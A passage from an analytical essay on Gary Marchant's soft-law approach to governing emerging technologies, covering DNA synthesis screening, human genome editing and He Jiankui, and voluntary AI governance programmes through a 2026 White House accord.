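Mandatory labelling of genetically modified food did less harm than its opponents had predicted. American biotechnology companies fought it for years, and Marchant co-wrote a book supporting their position. In the 2024 paper, he and his colleagues concede that the fight made the industry look as if it had something to hide. When Vermont and then Congress required labels, most shoppers took little notice, and a study of Vermont found that trust in the foods had risen. Marchant and his colleagues treat this as a lesson about transparency,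 but it is also an example of binding law increasing public trust after the industry had failed to do so by itself.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Marchant's main work on synthetic biology is about accidents and side effects. In *The Living Regulatory Challenges of Synthetic Biology* (2014), Mandel and Marchant examined useful products such as algae that make fuel and microbes that clean up pollution. They found gaps in the Toxic Substances Control Act, the statute most likely to apply. Regulators usually assume that risk rises with the quantity of a chemical, but a small quantity of a living organism can multiply and evolve. Mandel and Marchant thought Congress was unlikely to close the gaps soon and recommended soft law in the meantime.

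Mandel and Marchant explicitly set aside bioterrorism and other deliberate misuse. The best-known voluntary programme in synthetic biology deals with such misuse, so the arguments for it come from other people's work.

Laboratories often order DNA from commercial suppliers, who build it to match a sequence the customer sends. A supplier that screens its orders compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. A specialist reviews any match, because harmless genes that many microbes share can cause false alarms. The supplier also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. If it isn't satisfied, it can refuse the order or alert the authorities.

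Companies began screening without a legal requirement. By the mid-2000s many American and European suppliers were doing so, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA*, but their methods varied and a few refused to screen at all. In 2006 seven companies began working together to make their practices more consistent. Torrance and Kahl (2012) noted that the field had adopted few of its many proposed standards, and that screening was a notable exception. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009 whose members agree to screen, has estimated that its members hold about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

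Participation of 80 per cent would be very high for most codes of conduct, but it is weaker evidence of safety here than it would be for, say, a code on laboratory ventilation. Someone looking for dangerous DNA needs only one supplier that doesn't screen orders, and such a supplier also saves the cost of screening.

The US government first encouraged screening through voluntary guidance in 2010 and has since moved towards requiring it. In April 2024 the White House science office published a framework under which federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that screen. President Trump's executive order of May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, gave the office 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but the deadline passed without a new version. The administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, published that July, again called for making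 the use of such suppliers a condition of federal funding, this time with enforcement instead of reliance on suppliers' own assurances.

A funding condition does not cover customers who spend their own money. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in early 2026, would require the Commerce Department to write binding screening rules for suppliers. Voluntary screening gave these policymakers a working method and an industry that already used it, but no way to deal with the companies that refused to screen.

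### Treaties, soft law and dialogue on human genome editing

CRISPR is a method of changing DNA at a chosen place. Scientists adapted it from a defence that bacteria use against viruses. To use it, scientists make a short piece of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, that matches the sequence they want to change. The RNA guides a protein, usually Cas9, to that spot, and the protein cuts the DNA. As the cell repairs the break, scientists can delete, alter or insert genetic material. Earlier methods took far more work because they needed a specially designed protein for each target.

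When doctors edit the cells of a patient with a disease such as sickle cell, the changes end with that patient. Heritable genome editing alters embryos, eggs or sperm, so the changes, and any mistakes, can pass to later generations. In *Global Governance of Human Genome Editing*, Marchant (2021) concentrated on heritable editing and found national regulation of the non-heritable kind fairly adequate.

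He has compared three ways for countries to coordinate their rules. Treaties bind the states that join them, but few states join. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 prohibits heritable changes to the genome, and only 29 states, all European, had ratified it by 2021. In the early 2000s the United Nations tried to ban human cloning. Every country opposed cloning a baby, at least in theory, but the talks failed because countries could not agree on what counted as cloning or how to enforce a ban.

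Soft law is the second option. Marchant and Allenby (2017) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the right instrument depends on why countries want common rules. For gene-edited crops, the main worry is trade disputes, so they suggested shared principles for assessing risk. Insects engineered to spread a gene through a wild population can fly across borders, so for these they suggested talks between neighbouring regulators. For human gene editing, they thought the main worry was medical tourism, in which patients travel to countries that allow what their own forbids, and they recommended guidelines from professional societies.

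The third option is dialogue, in which regulators from different countries meet regularly and get to know one another. At around the same time, Marchant told a symposium at the University of Pennsylvania that this was probably the most effective of the three, according to The Regulatory Review's *Addressing the International Legal Challenges of Genetic Engineering*. He believed he had seen it work at three international meetings on nanotechnology that drew regulators from more than 20 countries.

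Within a short period, he recommended professional guidelines in one place and dialogue in another. By 2021 he no longer favored one over the other and expected a mixture of conferences, guidelines, journal policies and norms. This position is easier to defend but harder to test, because almost any outcome would fit it. None of his accounts offers much evidence that dialogue changed a country's rules.

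### Stem cell guidelines and He Jiankui

Marchant's favourite example of soft law "with more teeth" comes from stem cell research. The International Society for Stem Cell Research publishes guidelines on which experiments with human embryos are acceptable, and its 2016 edition prohibited implanting an edited embryo. In his 2021 essay for the Carnegie Council, Marchant wrote that scientists who want to publish in any top journal must show that they follow agreed standards. His longer review that year describes a slightly looser arrangement, in which *Nature* recommends the society's guidelines, asks authors who genetically modified embryos for an ethics statement, and sends the paper to an ethics consultant.

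The mechanism is plausible because scientists' careers depend on publication and journals have little to lose by refusing a paper. However, Marchant gives no count of papers refused or experiments abandoned. Journals also have no hold over people who don't need to publish. Marchant and Allenby's example of medical tourism is Americans travelling to Asia for stem cell treatments that are not approved at home. The clinics that sell these treatments want paying patients and would lose nothing if *Nature* rejected their papers. Marchant's best case of effective soft law therefore comes from a field where soft law fails to reach a large group of people.

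He Jiankui's case is more troubling because he was a scientist. In November 2018 he announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited in China to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. An international summit had concluded in 2015 that it would be "irresponsible" to proceed with such editing before the method was safe and society broadly agreed. Several American scientists and ethicists had known of his plans and did not report them. Marchant notes that some blamed this failure partly on the lack of any body to report to. A journal could have refused He Jiankui's paper, but only after the children had been born.

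Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui, and he lost his job. A Chinese court convicted him of illegal medical practice, fined him and sentenced him to three years in prison. Marchant concluded that the international norm against heritable editing was "probably the strongest governance tool currently in place", and that He's fate would deter others. But if fear of prison is what deters the next scientist, much of the deterrence comes from hard law. At least one scientist was not deterred. Conley, Davis and colleagues (2020) report in *A New Governance Approach to Regulating Human Genome Editing* that a Russian geneticist announced similar plans after He and had not given them up by September 2020.

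Marchant also cites the 14-day rule, under which scientists stop growing human embryos in the laboratory after two weeks. Twelve countries made it law, and many others observed it as a norm. For most of the rule's history, nobody knew how to keep an embryo alive that long, so it did not restrict research in practice. Laboratories came close to the limit in 2016, and in 2021 the stem cell society dropped its blanket ban on going further. The norm against heritable editing may face a similar test, since most of the bodies that support it object to the procedure only until someone shows that it is safe.

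Governments and scientists have mostly held their position since then. China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime in 2021. A third international summit, held in London in 2023, called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time", and in May 2025 three organisations in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

The pressure now comes from privately funded companies. In autumn 2025 an American start-up called Preventive announced it had raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing can be made safe. It said it would not use the technique in people until the research supported doing so. A company with its own investors doesn't need a research grant or a paper in *Nature*. In the United States, the firmer obstacle is a clause in the federal budget that stops the FDA from considering any trial of heritable editing, and Congress has to renew it every year.

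## What Marchant carries over to AI, and whether it fits

Most leading AI developers are more like Preventive than like a university laboratory. They spend investors' money and can release a product without a research grant or a journal's approval. Marchant and his co-authors have tried to work out what else might persuade such a company to follow a rule that no government enforces.

### Three incentives

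When Gutierrez and colleagues compared the *Jurimetrics* case studies, they found three incentives behind the programmes that had worked. Gutierrez explained them in the Carnegie Council podcast:

- **Government expectations.** A government issues guidance, and organisations follow it because they expect binding rules or other consequences if they don't.
- **Avoiding hard law.** An industry writes its own rules to keep legislators away, as the video-game publishers did with their ratings board.
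- **Self-interest.** Following the rules improves a company's reputation, protects it in court or benefits it in some other way.

The first two incentives both depend on the threat of government action. A company that is sure the government will never legislate can ignore official guidance and has no statute to head off. Self-interest would then be the only incentive left, and it gives a company no reason to follow a rule that costs more than it brings in.

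### The database of 634 programmes

To find out what voluntary rules for AI looked like, Marchant's centre searched for programmes on AI governance that met its definition of soft law and had appeared by 31 December 2019. It found 634. According to Gutierrez and Marchant's *How soft law is used in AI governance*, published by Brookings, the team labelled them using up to 107 variables and themes, including who had created each programme and whether it mentioned subjects such as transparency or job losses. About 90 per cent of the programmes dated from 2017 to 2019. Governments had created 36 per cent, more than any other group.

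The team also found that only 31 per cent of the programmes publicly disclosed any way of implementing or enforcing their provisions. It defined these mechanisms broadly to include both "levers", such as staff training or an outside audit, and "roles", such as an ethics committee or an employee who champions the rules.

The 31 per cent figure does not measure how many programmes work. A company that appoints a champion with no authority counts towards it just as much as one that pays for an independent audit. Gutierrez pointed out that some organisations may have mechanisms they never published. More importantly, the team coded documents, so it could not tell whether anyone had behaved differently because of them.

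The mix of programmes also affects the figure. *Soft law 2.0*, a summary of the project on the OECD's website, classes 54 per cent of the programmes as recommendations or strategies. A national AI strategy contains little that anyone could enforce, so enforcement mechanisms may be more common among the codes and standards that contain specific requirements for companies. The search also focused on programmes in English and stopped almost three years before ChatGPT's release.

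### Soft Law 2.0

Marchant said in the podcast that soft law was in crisis because there were "too many principles and not enough implementation". His remedy is to build incentives and mechanisms into a programme from the start. Marchant and Gutierrez (2023) call this approach "agile and effective" in the subtitle of *Soft Law 2.0*.

According to the OECD summary, people drafting a programme first decide what would motivate an organisation to comply, such as avoiding rigid legislation, obtaining insurance or a grant, or earning a good rating from an independent body. They then choose the levers and roles that will put the rules into practice. The summary adds that finding the best combination will take more experiments and research, so "effective" still largely describes an aim.

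### Following OpenAI's pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI and six other companies promised the White House that they would test their AI systems before release, using their own staff and outside experts. No statute required this. If OpenAI had then released a model without the outside tests, Marchant's forms of indirect enforcement would have affected the company in different ways, and some would have had almost no effect.

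The most direct way to enforce a voluntary code is through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. Marchant argued in 2019 that the FTC could act against a company that publicly commits to a code and then breaks it. The offence would be the misleading promise, so the FTC would not need a law on AI testing. The law firm Kelley Drye applied this argument to the White House commitments in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*. It cites as one precedent the FTC's 2014 settlements with 14 companies over the US–EU Safe Harbor, a voluntary privacy scheme.

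But the FTC decides whether to bring a case, and it usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Google's $22.5 million settlement in 2012, another of the firm's precedents, was for breaking an earlier FTC order. The agency also has a much weaker case if a company makes vague promises or none. OpenAI could therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less, the opposite of what Marchant wants.

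A court could act without the FTC, but only if someone suffered harm and sued. Marchant thinks a voluntary standard from a body such as IEEE could then be evidence of what reasonable care requires. The injured person could cite the industry's own pledge to argue that a careful developer would have run the outside tests. They would still have to show that the tests would probably have revealed the fault.

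An insurer could refuse to cover OpenAI's liability until it saw the test results. Marchant's precedent is nanotechnology. He says insurers greatly influenced the behaviour of many companies in that field, although he gave no examples in the podcast. The idea was undeveloped in AI when his centre built its database, which has seven categories of programme and none for insurance. A very large developer might bear its own losses rather than buy insurance.

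Business partners may have more influence, because OpenAI needs their money. A bank or hospital could refuse to buy a model that lacked an independent certificate. Marchant also suggests that developers pass rules down the supply chain to their users, but those rules would bind OpenAI's customers rather than OpenAI. Journals and grant-makers, which matter a great deal to stem cell researchers, have the least influence over a company that can raise its own money and publish on its own website.

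### A committee to coordinate the rules

Marchant's other main proposal deals with the number of programmes. There are more than 600, and he said in the podcast that no company can follow them all. In 2015 he and Wendell Wallach proposed a Governance Coordinating Committee, which would act like an orchestra conductor. It would collect the existing rules, look for gaps and contradictions, and warn of problems no programme covered. It would also score programmes against their own goals and bring the interested parties together to negotiate whatever was missing.

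Such a committee could record OpenAI's pledge and report on whether the company had kept it. It could not impose a penalty, but insurers and customers could act on its reports. Marchant left open who would pay for the committee, who would staff it and how it would keep its reputation as an honest broker. The Responsible NanoCode languished because its founders never solved its funding problem.

### How AI differs from the earlier cases

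In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held an AI counterpart to the biologists' 1975 Asilomar meeting, bringing leading AI researchers to the same conference centre. They agreed on 23 principles, including that people should be able to find out why an AI system has caused harm, and that developers should design highly autonomous systems so that their goals align with human values.

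In 2018 California's legislature passed a resolution supporting the principles, and Marchant suggested this might be the start of soft law "hardening" into regulation. But the resolution was not binding. The biologists' guidelines gained force because the NIH made them a condition of its grants a year after they were written, and AI companies have no comparable funder.

Marchant concedes that AI is harder to govern with soft law in three respects. In his 2021 essay for the Carnegie Council, he wrote that AI's "black-box nature" makes transparency difficult. This makes it harder to follow the 2017 principle about explaining harm, and harder for auditors to judge whether a system is safe.

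He also wrote that outsiders struggle to participate meaningfully because the technology is hard to understand. He has seen some progress at IEEE, which lets non-members join its working groups on AI ethics. When the pandemic moved the meetings online, philosophy students could work on a standard alongside experts from large companies. Their participation improves the drafting of standards but gives them no influence over whether a company adopts the result.

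His last concession weakens his case the most. He wrote that guidelines work best when every company has a reason to follow them, such as making products work together. Following AI guidelines may instead mean giving up profit, and his example is not deploying ways to manipulate people. Companies then have a financial reason to ignore the guidelines, so the programme has to rely on pressure from governments, courts, insurers or customers.

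### Ethics washing, delay and legitimacy

Marchant accepts that ethics washing happens, and in the podcast he said companies such as Boeing, Facebook and Theranos had earned the public's distrust. He responds that a programme must state its principles and also show how it will carry them out. This is sensible, but by his count about two-thirds of AI programmes did not publicly meet this requirement.

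His side has a weaker answer on delay. Anja Kaspersen, who hosted the podcast, asked whether soft law might cause hard law to fall behind. Gutierrez replied that legislation is always slow because so many people have to agree on it. That may be true, but it leaves open whether voluntary rules slow legislation further. The second incentive implies that they sometimes do, since the aim is to keep legislators from acting. In April 2018 the European Commission chose guidelines for AI, although many members of the European Parliament wanted binding rules. It proposed the AI Act three years later. The guidelines may have helped the Commission write a better law, or they may just have delayed it.

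Marchant said that critics in Europe call proposals for industry to govern AI undemocratic. He replies that self-regulation is only one kind of soft law, and that European governments rely heavily on the others. Government bodies alone led about half of the European programmes in his database. But an official guideline can also avoid democratic scrutiny, because an agency can often issue one without a vote or a public comment period. Rubin and Sax made a similar complaint about the FDA's food consultation.

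Hadfield and Clark think that trade-offs of this kind belong to law and politics, where citizens can hold decision-makers to account (*Regulatory Markets*, 2026). Under their alternative, a government would set the outcomes it wants and require companies to buy oversight from private regulators it licenses. This would keep some of the flexibility Marchant values, but it would need a statute and so would run into the obstacles he describes. Clark works at Anthropic, an AI company that such a system would presumably regulate.

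### The missing comparison

The case studies can show which features the successful programmes shared, but not whether soft law worked better than the alternatives, because they have no comparison group. Even comparing companies that joined a programme with companies that stayed out would not be enough. Marchant wrote in 2019 that the "good guys" comply and the "bad guys" do not, so members might behave better just because they were more careful to begin with.

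The theory of incentives has a related weakness, because it was derived from programmes whose results were already known. It is usually possible to find an incentive behind a success after it has happened, so a prediction made in advance would be better evidence.

The project's funding is also a reason to have other people run the tests. The Charles Koch Foundation, which belongs to a network of free-market philanthropies, paid for the original project and then gave $430,000 for further work in 2023 and 2024, according to Arizona State University's *Soft Law Governance of Artificial Intelligence Phase 2*. The work has not been one-sided, though. In a special issue that Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021) introduced, two contributors from the Charles Koch Institute called for hard law on governments' use of facial recognition, and soft law only for commercial uses.

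AI may eventually provide a better comparison, because the same companies sell similar models under binding rules in Europe and mostly voluntary ones in the United States. Marchant called this "an interesting experiment" in 2021. The comparison won't be perfect, since a company that changes a model to satisfy European law may sell the changed version everywhere.

### The forecast, seven years on

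In 2019 Marchant predicted "sporadic piecemeal" regulation of AI over the next few years. In *Regulating Machine Learning*, Marchant (2023) repeated the forecast for the United States, where he thought Congress would need a major accident or abuse before it acted. But he expected the European Union to complete its AI Act in 2023 and apply it from 2024. His dates for the Act were only slightly too early, but he had not forecast a comprehensive European law in 2019.

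The AI Act does lend some support to his worries about hard law, because the technology changed while the law was still being drafted. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that legislators defined a "serious incident" with complete AI systems in mind and did not adapt the definition when they added rules for the underlying models. The institute considers a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and finds that only one of the definition's four categories, serious harm to property or the environment, could plausibly apply.

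Even so, the Act gives regulators powers that no voluntary programme has. The Next Web (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* that since August the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Soft law has also been slower than Marchant expected. In 2019 he listed 14 IEEE standards on AI ethics that were due by the end of 2021. In February 2023 he still described the series as under development, although IEEE had published some of it. His own working group's governance standard was also unfinished. By comparison, the EU took about three years to turn its proposal into law. Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation* had warned in 2020 that standards can take years and are not always faster than legislation.

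The American half of the forecast has held up much better. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, and the states have acted separately. In early 2026 the law firm Baker Botts described Colorado's AI Act as the first comprehensive American statute on "high-risk" AI, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Colorado had already postponed the act from February to June 2026, and President Trump had singled it out as excessive in a December 2025 executive order. *Preemption is No Panacea* (Miller and Riddle, 2026) describes opposition from both parties to proposals for federal law to override state AI rules.

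The pacing problem explains only part of this. *Governing AI Without Agencies* also predicts that the United States will rely on soft law in the near term, but largely because the Supreme Court has weakened federal agencies and AI policy changes with each president. Smith's *Reflections from the 2025 Soft Law Summit* reports that the law professor Aram Gavoor argued that industries would increasingly have to fill the regulatory gap. He was speaking at an October 2025 summit that Marchant's centre helped to organise. If courts and presidents have created much of that gap, a different court or president could narrow it, however fast AI develops.

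### The White House accord

The Trump administration has relied mostly on voluntary measures for advanced AI. In June 2026 it issued an executive order that asks companies to submit unreleased models for federal review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, calls the order "a textbook example of soft law". The order also forbids mandatory licensing of AI development. On Marchant's theory that is a mistake, because it removes one of the threats that make companies take voluntary rules seriously.

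On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026), from the law firm, describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

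Marchant developed his theory years before the accord, so he may not share the view of the accord that his theory implies. By the standards of his database, the accord is well designed. It has deadlines, people inside each company responsible for safety, and checks by outsiders. But the order of the deadlines is odd, because companies have to hire auditors before the minimum standards are due.

With licensing ruled out, the companies have less to fear from federal regulation, but they still need the goodwill of an administration that awards contracts and controls exports. In that respect the accord looks a little like the FDA's food consultation, where companies cooperate with an agency that has power over them. The theory suggests that all six will probably hire auditors on time, because auditors are cheap and failing to hire them would be embarrassing. It gives much less reason to expect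 a company to delay a profitable model because an auditor found a fault.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of the AI industry, expects voluntary measures to fail. Less than a week after the signing, Moriarty (2026) reported in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* that Marcus considered self-regulation and the White House's safety frameworks insufficient. At the December deadline, outsiders will learn only whether the companies have hired auditors. To judge Marcus's claim, they would also need to know what the auditors were allowed to examine and what each company did after a bad report.
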